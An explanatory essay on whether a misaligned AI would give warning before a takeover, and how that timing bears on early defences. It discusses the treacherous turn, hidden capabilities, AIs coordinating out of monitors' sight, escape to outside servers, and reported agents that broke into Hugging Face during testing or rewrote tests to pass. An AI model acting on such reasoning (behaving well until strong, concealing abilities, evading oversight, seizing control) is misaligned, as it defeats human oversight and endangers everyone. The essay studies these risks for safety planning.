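# Would a misaligned AI give warning? What the timing of the risk means for building defences early

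## The disagreement and the terms it needs

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI system could pursue aims nobody intended and become too capable for people to stop. Work on defences can begin before any such system exists. Engineers can make ordinary software harder to break into, companies can monitor their AI systems more closely, researchers can look for training methods that produce the intended aims, and governments can prepare to halt AI development. This work takes money and the time of scarce specialists. The practical question is whether to commit them before anyone has seen such a system.

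Waiting has some merit, because a defence against an unseen system may guard against the wrong thing and institutions tend to keep bad rules. But a defence that takes three years to build is little use if the first clear evidence of danger comes one year before the danger itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind call this tension an "evidence dilemma". The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that matches the most skilled people across a wide range of non-physical work. They argue that preparation for the most severe harms has to come before clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them. An early defence is a protective measure built before that evidence appears. Shah and colleagues still put off the more speculative risks, including new dangers from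 AI far beyond human ability, so accepting the dilemma leaves open how far ahead to prepare.

Much of the answer depends on when the risk arrives and what people will see before then. People who all take the danger seriously disagree about this. Some expect a single moment that nobody can recognise beforehand, while others expect months or years in which weaker systems fail visibly.

### Misalignment, takeover and warning

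A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program is misaligned on a small scale if it rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. Definitions differ on borderline cases. Shah and colleagues count only cases in which the system knowingly, in a broad sense of the word, causes harm against the developer's intent. If an AI burned out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, they would call that a mistake rather than misalignment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts any behaviour out of line with human values, instructions, goals or intent. Under this wider definition, more of today's failures count as early cases of misalignment, and so as warnings.

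Takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, for example when AI agents run a country's communications and weapons and no government can switch them off. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described it in a lecture series reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said the AI systems would "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. A takeover would not have to kill anyone, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

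Takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. If an AI system matches a good research engineer, and two years later no human team can compete with its successors at anything, the takeoff has lasted two years.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals the danger while there is still time to act. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited weaknesses in their test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, described incidents of this kind as early warning shots. Others use the phrase more loosely. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano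 applies it to a surge of AI results in mathematics, which alarmed people by its pace but harmed nobody and involved no misbehaviour.

A usable warning is a sign that people notice, understand correctly, and receive early enough to act on. For example, a company might catch an AI agent copying itself to an outside server and publish the records while such agents are still easy to shut down. The definition draws on *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that gives eight criteria for a successful warning shot. Several of them concern what people do afterwards, which is separate from whether they had the information.

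Each part of the definition can fail on its own. Everyone would notice a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen, but they might never connect it with AI. The essay points out that researchers have not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even where the 1918 influenza began, and a pathogen need carry no trace of the tools used to design it. A warning can also come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a researcher who, when asked what would change their mind about the danger, answered that an AI would have to take control of a data centre. According to the essay, this would probably be too late. The Hugging Face agents did something similar on a small scale when they took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation, but people found out in time to stop them.

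The warning period is the time between the first usable warning and the point after which nobody can prevent a takeover. If the company in the example above publishes its records in March, and by December no one could stop an AI that tried to take control, the warning period is nine months. The period starts when people understand a sign, which may be long after the first odd behaviour. People therefore have some control over its length, since better monitoring can start it earlier and misreading an incident can delay it by months.

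### When the risk falls, and whether anyone can see it coming

Discussions of timing often conflate two questions. One is whether the risk is bunched, with most of the chance of a takeover falling in one short stretch, or spread over a long one. The other is whether people can get a usable warning of the danger.

OpenAI's page merges the two questions. The company writes that it used to see the arrival of AGI as one discontinuous moment, and now sees the first AGI as a point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In its account, people in a discontinuous world can only practise for the moment, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. In a continuous world, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The page therefore covers two combinations, a single moment with little to learn from and a series of steps with lessons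 at each, although the two questions taken separately allow four.

| | People get a usable warning | People get no usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is bunched in time | A company's tests and forecasts show, a year ahead, that its next system will be able to run AI research without people. Nearly all the danger lies in the weeks after that system starts work, and everyone involved knows it. | An AI system behaves well in every test for two years. It takes control in the first week in which it is able to. |
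| The risk is spread over time | For several years AI agents cheat, lie about their results and break into other companies' computers. Engineers trace the failures, and each generation of defences is better than the last. | Companies hand more work to AI each year. Things go wrong often, but people blame hackers, bad managers or foreign governments, and nobody connects the cases before control has gone. |

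Most of the debate is about two scenarios, one in which an AI system behaves well until it strikes and one in which there is a long series of visible failures. The other two scenarios get less attention than they deserve.

Shah and colleagues single out AI that does machine-learning research at expert level as a threshold worth watching, because such AI could speed up its own improvement. If that happens, they think there is a significant chance of a large jump in capability over a short period of calendar time. Even so, developers can name the threshold in advance, test for it, and have defences ready. They may not learn from the test whether the system that crosses the threshold is misaligned, but knowing when the risk rises is still valuable.

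Risk can also accumulate in plain sight without anyone recognising it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses the usual term for this, "frog boiling", in which people get used to each new normal and are never alarmed. Its example is military command, where AI has taken on more of the work in small steps since 2017. Even a takeover already under way might not look like one. In the same lectures, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano expects that a person in the street could not tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. The defences that remain most useful in that situation are those that work without anyone identifying the cause. A well-secured hospital network, for example, resists an intruder whether or not anyone knows who or what the intruder is.

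### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

Progress is "continuous" if there are no large jumps in ability when computing power and research effort grow steadily. Continuous progress can still be very fast, although people take the word to mean "slow".

A hypothetical score shows the difference between fast progress and discontinuous progress. Suppose AI ability scores 1 today. At 8, systems misbehave badly enough to give a usable warning, and at 64 a system could take over. If the score doubles every year, the warning comes at year three and the danger at year six. If it doubles every month, it passes through the same numbers, but the warning period shrinks from three years to three months. Neither case involves a jump. Now suppose instead that the score rises to 4 over ten years, and then a new training method takes it to 64 in one release. Progress is slow for a decade and then discontinuous,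 and there is no warning because no system ever scored 8.

There is a nastier version of the smooth case, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Shah and colleagues discuss a simplified growth model for this. With all the research automated and computing power fixed, it reduces to

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{\gamma}$$

where *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *k* is a constant, and *γ* reflects how far each improvement helps in finding the next. In this equation every doubling takes 2^(1−*γ*) times as long as the one before. At *γ* = 1 the doubling time stays fixed. At *γ* = 2 it halves each time. Start from a doubling time of twelve months, and the invented score reaches 8 after 21 months and 64 less than three months later. The curve is smooth throughout. Whether real research has a *γ* above 1 is an open empirical question, and the model leaves out the experiments that researchers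 need as well as ideas.

Shah and colleagues tie continuity to the inputs of AI progress and make no claim about calendar time. Automated researchers count as research effort, so progress that looks like a sudden jump over calendar time can still be on trend when plotted against effort. Their plan relies on this kind of continuity, and they say safety work will probably need AI assistance to keep pace.

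Older writing can mislead readers because it often uses "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time than an abrupt one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous from one millimetre to the next but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

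The confusion has practical consequences. OpenAI claims that a continuous world favours learning by trial and error. It also expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a signed opinion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit critical of the race to build more powerful AI, replies that such a change would be an upheaval even if it were predictable, and that being able to extrapolate it would not make it safe.

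That criticism is sound, but continuity still has some value because it ensures that systems of middling ability exist before the dangerous ones. The speed of progress then determines how long people have with them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car, where perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to react. It also lists the counterargument that AI may speed up the detection of problems and the response to them. Neither continuity nor speed determines whether a system at 8 on the invented scale would look dangerous to the people testing it.

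### Four kinds of defence

"Defence" covers very different things in this debate, and an argument for one kind can be no argument at all for another.

- (a) Protection of society. This includes secure software, quick repair of weaknesses in power and water systems, and preparation for pandemics, such as stocks of protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater and cleaner indoor air. Most of it helps against human attackers and natural disasters too.
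- (b) Monitoring and security inside AI companies. Shah and colleagues propose to treat an AI system as security staff would treat an untrusted insider, with limits on what it can reach and checks on what it does. Companies also need to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft.
- (c) Alignment research, which seeks ways to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. One branch uses AI to help people judge work that they could not judge unaided.
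- (d) Institutions able to slow or stop development. A company can hold back its own next system; slowing the whole field takes governments and agreements between rivals.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a statement that touches on all four. The company promised to do technical work on alignment and monitoring, build defensive systems and, where necessary, unilaterally halt further scaling. It added that "broader interventions are required".

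Someone who expects the danger to arrive in a single unrecognisable moment will give priority to institutions that can stop AI development. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that once a hostile superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) exists, humanity has in effect already lost. If so, hardened power grids would come into use too late. Company monitoring looks hardly better, since the MIRI piece argues that a sufficiently capable system could probably get around nearly any security measure that humans design. Alignment research remains important, but it has to work without a failed attempt to learn from. Protecting society might even do harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that a public alarmed by an AI disaster may put its energy into resilience and more AI for defence, and leave AI development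 alone.

Someone who expects a long run of failures would put (b) first, because monitoring limits the damage from today's systems and also reveals failures that alignment researchers can learn from. Protecting society becomes more worthwhile too, since good defences may well stop a system of middling ability, though they would not stop a superintelligence. OpenAI argues for layered safeguards on similar grounds, because several imperfect defences would all have to fail at once. Institutions that can stop development also matter, but they can start small and grow as incidents strengthen the case for them.

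The kinds also depend on one another. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano argues that weak security at AI companies would make it risky to slow down later, because somebody could steal the system, or the methods for building it, while its makers held it back. Without (b), (d) may be too risky to use when it is needed.

Christiano's views show that a person's policy can't always be inferred from their view of the timing. He thinks that warnings have come. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the Hugging Face break-in unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, and mainly lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted to take over completely. But he also thinks a takeover could come within a year, so he wants development to slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions to slow it later.

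## The case that the risk lies in one moment without warning

Christiano thinks the warnings have already come. Others who are at least as worried expect no useful warning. They think the failures people get to see all come from systems too weak to take over, and that the decisive failure will come from a system strong enough to do so.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the core of this argument in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky restated it in 2022, and he and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, gave it book length in 2025. Joined together, their versions run as follows:

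1. At some point somebody builds an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in a takeover if it tried.
2. Until then, people survive an AI's failures and can learn from them. After that, one failure is the last.
3. An AI with unintended aims has reason to behave well while it is weak and to act on those aims once it can win. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.
4. Safe testing is only possible while the AI is weak, so good results are poor evidence of what it will do later.
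5. The methods that give an AI its aims must therefore work on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try: the first time people rely on an AI's motives alone, because it could take over if it chose to. They may not know at the time that this is it.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually over many years. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become less common. People conclude, on good statistical evidence, that smarter AI is safer AI. Eventually a research group has a promising general AI in a sealed test environment. By then, anyone who still objects has a long record of false alarms. The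 test results are excellent, so the researchers let the system out.

In Bostrom's story, people correctly observe that weak AI systems become safer as they get smarter. But past a certain point, greater intelligence makes a system with the wrong aims more dangerous, and the earlier trend does not show where that point lies. Such a system cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike "without warning or provocation". The actual record is already less reassuring than the story, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were among the more capable of their time. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can reply that those agents were not yet good enough at hiding.

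Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, as a story about one machine that bides its time to survive. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar aims. It might even malfunction in an interesting way, so that the engineers who examined it would believe they had learned something and trust the next system more. This possibility makes it harder to learn from failures, because the failure itself could be part of the deception.

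Another of his variants involves no deception at first. Suppose an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can only do this by being helpful, pleasant and profitable. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Nobody could have caught this AI plotting during its tests, because it wasn't plotting yet. Its aim was wrong from the start, but during the tests it led to the same behaviour as the right aim would have.

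How much this undermines testing depends on how often an AI with hidden aims would slip. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its AI has the intended aims or hidden ones. An AI with the intended aims passes every test, while one with hidden aims fails each test with probability *s*, independently of the others. After *n* passes in a row,

$$P(\text{hidden aims})=\frac{(1-s)^n}{1+(1-s)^n}$$

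If *s* is one in twenty, a hundred passes bring the probability down from 50% to about 0.6%. If *s* is one in a thousand, they bring it down only to about 47%. If *s* is zero, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the company runs. The treacherous turn amounts to the claim that *s* approaches zero as AI systems become more capable. In the sponsor example, *s* is zero from the start, because the AI has nothing to reveal until it thinks of the electrodes.

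In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom to religious philosophers who defend God's existence against the evidence of pointless suffering. They argue that human minds are too limited to judge whether suffering that seems pointless really is. Bostrom, he argues, similarly rules out inferring that an AI is benevolent from the fact that it seems so. Danaher, who writes with some sympathy for Bostrom's side, thinks the comparison might reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or might supply a further reason to hold it.

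Both readings make sense. If good behaviour could never count in an AI's favour, the standard of proof looks impossible to meet. But if that standard is right, nobody should build the AI. The formula suggests a less drastic answer, that the slip rate limits how much testing is worth. Researchers can try to estimate that rate for particular systems, at least those that are not yet good at hiding.

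### One try, and no rehearsal under real conditions

Yudkowsky's version puts less weight on deceit. In a 2022 passage quoted by Carlsmith (2024) in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but argues that they can't correct a sufficiently catastrophic error once a stronger one is running. If people could go back four years and try again every time an AI destroyed the world, he thinks they would find out within a hundred years which of their ideas worked. He is therefore claiming that people can't use trial and error, the usual way of solving hard problems, and not that the problem is insoluble. There is also no list of the things that must go right.

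The first critical try could come months before a company decides whether to release anything, because Yudkowsky's examples don't depend on a launch. One is an AI smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. Another is an AI that can treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has any channel through which to influence them. Either system would be dangerous while its makers were still reading its answers in the laboratory.

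Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same distinction and calls the two periods Before and After. Before is the period when the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. Once that period ends, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so the AI must never make one. Engineers do all their testing Before, and what they build has to keep working After.

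Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses his power. This is a bad test because the townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up or deny him the real job. As real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election, which he can't do as mock dictator. If he behaves well in the town, he may be decent, or he may just want to become the real dictator.

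One response is to deceive the AI in turn, by building a simulation convincing enough that it believes it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could try this, or could try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do. But either approach needs a theory that connects the AI's state in the laboratory with its state when the opportunity is real, and nobody can have tested that theory beforehand in the real situation. The problem gets worse if the AI builds smarter successors, whose inner workings may differ from anything people have studied.

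Engineers sometimes succeed at problems they cannot fully test in advance. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler discusses the book's comparison with space probes. Tests only approximate the conditions a craft will meet in the atmosphere of Mars, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its designers failed to anticipate something, even though they understood the physics of flight very well. The equivalent understanding for AI would be a predictive science of how artificial minds change as they grow more capable, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the field has nothing close to one.

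Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, disputes the Bob example, arguing that AI systems will rise through many real posts before anyone puts them in charge of a country. That would change how much people could learn Before, but it would not by itself eliminate the After.

### Why gradual progress does not remove the moment

Early statements of the danger stressed speed. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) says the move from human to machine control might be "quite sudden and rapid". Readers who learned the argument in that form often suppose that evidence of steady progress refutes it. Its proponents reply that even if progress comes in small steps, people must still pass from failures they learn from to failures they do not survive.

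Suppose six generations of AI appear a year apart, and the chance that each would succeed if it tried to take over is 1%, 5%, 15%, 40%, 75% and 95%. The chance rises without any great leap between generations. Carlsmith similarly notes in a footnote that because success is a matter of probability, there may be no specific moment when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, just a succession of systems with better and better odds.

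The behaviour of those systems could still change all at once. Suppose each AI has the same unintended aims and values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on as it is at *u*. It attempts a takeover when its chance of success is higher than *u*. If *u* is 0.3, the first three generations behave perfectly and the fourth makes an attempt that has a 60% chance of failing, so people would probably get a spectacular warning. If *u* is 0.9, with the same growth in ability, the first five generations behave perfectly and the sixth makes an attempt that has only a 5% chance of failing.

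People who hold this view are right that the argument does not depend on a jump. But it does require the AI to be patient, which they tend to treat as part of being intelligent. An AI will wait if it expects to be around later, or if it expects its successors to share its goals, like Bostrom's AI that accepts its own shutdown. An AI that expects its makers to replace it with one that has different goals loses its chance by waiting, so it may act even when it is unlikely to succeed. The claim that there will be no warning therefore depends partly on what AI systems want and what they believe about their successors, and the general argument does not establish either.

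Surviving the first critical try would not end the danger, because somebody may then build a more powerful AI that could also take over. If ten such systems are built, and each has an independent 90% chance of having safe motives, the probability that all ten have safe motives is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true chances would not be independent, since developers learn from each system and reuse their methods. Reusing a sound method may make all ten systems safe, but if the method has a hidden flaw, all ten may have it.

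### Whether there has to be such a moment

The numbered argument assumes that some AI will one day be able to take over. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, doubts that this is inevitable. He also argues that a "first critical try" is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely, which needs a separate argument. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try, because anyone who is wrong about whether it contains deadly poison cannot learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because the chance of poison is tiny.

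He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working up through lower-stakes situations that resemble the real one. Yudkowsky's underlying worry is that AI offers no lower-stakes situations that are similar enough, which Carlsmith treats as a separate claim. A try can also seem risky to people when every way of going about it is in fact safe. For example, ordinary training may not produce AI systems that fake good behaviour. People could then survive without having solved the problem, although going ahead without knowing this would still be extremely reckless.

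Carlsmith then separates four ways in which AI systems could come to hold a decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | What disaster requires | How avoidable he thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, with no help from other AIs | That this AI tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordinated | A group of AIs that are able to act together | That all of them try, and coordinate | Harder, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others |
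| Short-term correlated | A set of AIs that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | That all of them make this choice at nearly the same time | Hardest, because it is not enough to stop them communicating |
| Long-term correlated | A set of AIs that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | That all of them make this choice before people can put things right | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

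Most discussion of a first critical try assumes the unilateral kind, in which a single AI could take power on its own. Carlsmith argues that people should try to prevent this situation from arising. If power, including power from AI, stays widely spread, and defensive technology is good and keeps improving, no single AI would succeed however much it wanted to, so people's safety would not depend entirely on the motives of any one system. He admits this could be difficult to achieve if one AI can copy and improve itself very quickly, or starts out far ahead of everything else.

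The trouble is that the defences are likely to consist of other AIs. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent AI doing the security, and checking the work of an AI whose behaviour humans can't follow may require another AI. People would then have prevented one AI from holding an advantage alone by handing power to a group of AIs that might hold it if they coordinated. Carlsmith thinks this outcome is likely if development continues unabated, but not certain. AIs that restrain each other may have no way to plan in private. Some of the restraint could also come from AI tools that do not pursue goals, ordinary technology whose workings humans can verify, or humans themselves. He says the study of how AI systems might coordinate is neglected.

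A whole group of AIs would have to turn on people, and the chance of that depends on how independent the AIs are of one another. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of having dangerous aims, the chance that all ten did would be one in ten billion. But if one training method produced all ten, and that method had a 10% chance of producing dangerous aims, the chance would be about one in ten.

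There may be few separate AI agents to begin with. Carlsmith counts copies of a system as one agent when they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the number in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. A takeover by millions of AI workers could then require a decision by one agent, or agreement among a handful.

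In the correlated cases, the AIs act without any agreement between them. One AI might escape from its developer and spread across servers in one country, and later a different AI, which may never have heard of the first escape, might do the same in another. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but they may not have if the gap is only days. Carlsmith gives two reasons why uncoordinated AIs might act at nearly the same time. A war or a natural disaster could make seizing power easier for all of them at once. Or one AI could act openly, and the others could follow because they want a share of the gains or expect their own position to worsen if people catch the first one and tighten controls.

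The four kinds allow very different amounts of warning, which matters more here than how avoidable they are. The unilateral kind fits the picture of one unannounced moment exactly, since a single AI has only its own plans to hide. A coordinated takeover needs communication, and people might intercept any message or another AI might report it. The short-term correlated kind starts with a visible event, but that event may set off the rest, so people would have only days to act. The long-term correlated kind can hardly happen without a long series of visible incidents, so if people lose control this way, they will have had many warnings and failed to deal with them.

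The case for a moment without warning is therefore strongest for one very capable AI, or for a few that can plan together unobserved. It weakens as more AIs have to misbehave and as they do so over a longer period.

### Why people may not recognise the moment

Carlsmith says that we "won't necessarily know" when the first critical try is under way. He says this about the unilateral kind, which is the easiest to describe. A developer may believe that its AI is still too weak to be dangerous. Carlsmith expects many near-term arguments for the safety of an AI system to rest on claims of this sort, that the system could not do a certain thing even if it tried. He points out that relying on such a claim to avoid disaster is itself a critical try. If the claim is wrong, the developer is already depending on the AI's motives without knowing it.

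An AI could also encourage the mistake by hiding its abilities. Danaher quotes Bostrom's remark that an unfriendly AI may become smart enough to see that it is "better off concealing some of its capability gains". A developer that used measurements of ability to decide when to start worrying about an AI's motives would then be relying on those motives for accurate measurements. The developer could still estimate ability without the AI's cooperation, for instance from the amount of computing power used to train it, but such estimates are rough and only useful with a wide margin of safety.

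In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, except the top one, which explodes and kills everybody. No one knows how many rungs there are, so a climber who means to stop just short of the top can't tell when to stop. The comparison depends on the assumption that climbers can learn nothing from the lower rungs about what is above, which people on the other side of the debate deny.

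### The point of no return

People may run out of time well before any AI could take over. In Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. He thinks this could come years before an AI system is giving orders to anybody, and he offers three ways it might happen:

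- A company has a superhuman AI locked in a test environment. Nobody knows how to give it the right aims, rivals are about to finish their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The takeover itself may take years, but nothing can now prevent it.
- Many weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy. Ability improves much faster than safety does, and so much money depends on it that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power.
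- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that companies and governments will no longer take the risk seriously.

The last two can happen even if no AI is able to take over or wants to. In both, people have lost the capacity to respond, so the warning period may end well before the first critical try. A defence that would be ready just in time for the dangerous system could still be too late, because by then nobody would be willing or able to use it.

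One part of Kokotajlo's argument doesn't fit well with the picture of a single moment. He allows that people might gradually lose influence over the future across several years, and that the loss might already have begun. If so, there is no single date to prepare for, and every year of delay does some harm.

### What the view implies for each kind of defence

Someone who holds the strong form of this view will expect little from efforts to protect society. Yudkowsky describes a hostile superintelligence that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, gets an unwitting person to mix the resulting proteins, and ends up with tiny machines that kill everyone on Earth within the same second. He offers this scenario, whether or not it is physically realistic, as a lower bound on what a much smarter opponent could do.

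In Carlsmith's analysis, protective measures would serve to keep any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage, not to defeat one that already has it. Each hospital network that is harder to break into, and each laboratory that screens its DNA orders, raises the level of ability an AI would need to take over. Measures that do not depend on AI agents are especially valuable, because they limit what one AI could do alone without adding to what several could do together. It is doubtful that such measures could keep up with systems far beyond human ability. But they could plausibly delay the point at which a takeover could succeed, which is worth something even to someone who expects that point to come eventually.

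Monitoring inside AI companies is a poor way to collect evidence of an AI's good character, for the reasons the slip-rate formula shows, but it works better as a restraint. AIs that cannot exchange messages unobserved will find it hard to plan together. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination may be an important line of defence with systems only somewhat above human ability, but he expects it to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones working in settings that people cannot follow.

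On this view, alignment research is still highly valuable, but the priorities change. The *Resources for Chapter 10* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. Because researchers could not learn from a failed attempt, the view favours theory that can predict how an AI will behave in untested conditions. Yudkowsky thinks the answers could be simple. He has said that if a textbook arrived today from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. The difficulty is finding those ideas without the hundred years of failed attempts.

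That leaves the ability to halt, but one developer's caution is not enough. Yudkowsky argues that building a system as safe as a sponge does not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. In 2022 he guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. He concluded that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere. The 2025 book therefore calls for a near-total ban on AI development.

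If no warning is coming, governments that wait for one before halting AI development will never halt it. They would have to base the decision on something else, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run or an AI's ability to do AI research without people, and set the limit far enough below the danger to allow for measurement errors and concealment. They would also have to act while a halt was still politically possible, which on Kokotajlo's account may not be for long. Yudkowsky and Soares have doubts about how the public would react even if a warning came, so they would not want to rely on an incident to create the political will.

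The strong form of the view would require a policy of large sacrifices, based on an argument that, by design, little evidence from present systems could overturn. Carlsmith's version is easier to act on gradually. It holds that people can postpone the first critical try, and perhaps avoid it for single AIs, and that every kind of defence is useful before that point. But it depends on the world staying strong relative to each new system, and people have to build that strength before the system exists.

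## The case that the risk is spread over a long run of failures

Those who expect a gradual transition think people will get plenty of practice before a dangerous system exists. AIs that can do part of what a takeover requires should arrive well before any AI that can do all of it. Some will have unintended aims, and some of those will act too early and fail visibly. The failures get bigger as the systems improve, but people repair their defences after each one, so they never have to risk everything on a system unlike any they have seen.

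Other researchers also expect gradual change but don't find it reassuring, because they think people could lose control in small steps that nobody would call failures.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI. That version would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as AGI would. He expected a slow takeoff, as measured by the growth of the whole economy.

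Gradual progress affects how strong a new AI is relative to the world around it, as well as how much warning people get. An AI that could have overpowered the world of 2018 would arrive later, when companies and armies already had AIs nearly as good. Suppose a new AI could have broken into any bank with the defences banks had five years earlier. If weaker AIs have been breaking into one bank in five since then, banks have been able to study those break-ins and use AI tools to find their own weak points. The new AI may now get into only one bank in ten.

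The public may not see the slightly worse version, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the example of self-driving cars. On Christiano's model, AIs that can drive come long before superintelligence, and they add to economic output and to a general sense that exciting things are going on. Yudkowsky answers that this may not matter, because the world could end before governments approve the cars. He doesn't dispute Christiano's claim about the order of inventions here, but if the weaker versions stay inside laboratories, only their developers get the warning.

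AI abilities also develop unevenly. A takeover would probably need an AI that can break into computers, deceive people, obtain money and keep a plan going for weeks when things go wrong. An AI that is very good at breaking into computers but poor at keeping a plan going will make attempts that fail partway through. Suppose a takeover takes 50 steps, all of which have to work. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan about once in two hundred attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time.

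These figures give some support to each side. An AI that tries at the 90% level will almost certainly fail, probably where people can see it. But cutting the error rate tenfold raises the plan's chance of success from almost zero to better than even. There will therefore be a long run of failures only if reliability improves slowly or many AIs make an attempt while the odds are still poor.

Many misaligned AIs may act early, because companies replace their models every few months and a model with unusual aims can't wait for long. Suppose companies release thirty misaligned models over several years, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of acting rashly enough for people to catch it. The chance that people catch none of them is about 4%. If the models share a training method that makes them all cautious, people may catch none. But if people catch one, they learn something about all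 the others. Barak makes the related point that AIs will hold many lesser posts before anyone trusts them with a country.

### What a developer can assume if progress is continuous

Shah and colleagues build their safety plan on the assumption that progress is continuous. If that is right, developers can prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and leave the rest for later, instead of building defences that would hold against an arbitrarily capable AI. For example, a developer could extrapolate the trend in hacking ability and strengthen its test environments before any model can copy its own weights to an outside server. Testing should also reveal mistaken assumptions as the systems improve.

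The plan can cope with some surprises. Shah and colleagues set three limits on them:

- A surprise must not be too large. A model should not go from complete inability at a task to reliable success in one step. The severe harms that concern them depend on complex plans, and those need reliable performance.
- Surprises must not come too often, because an emergency effort to deal with each one is expensive.
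- They must not be too general. If only one ability leaps ahead, weakness in the others limits what the AI can do with it.

The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and at some point nobody can afford them.

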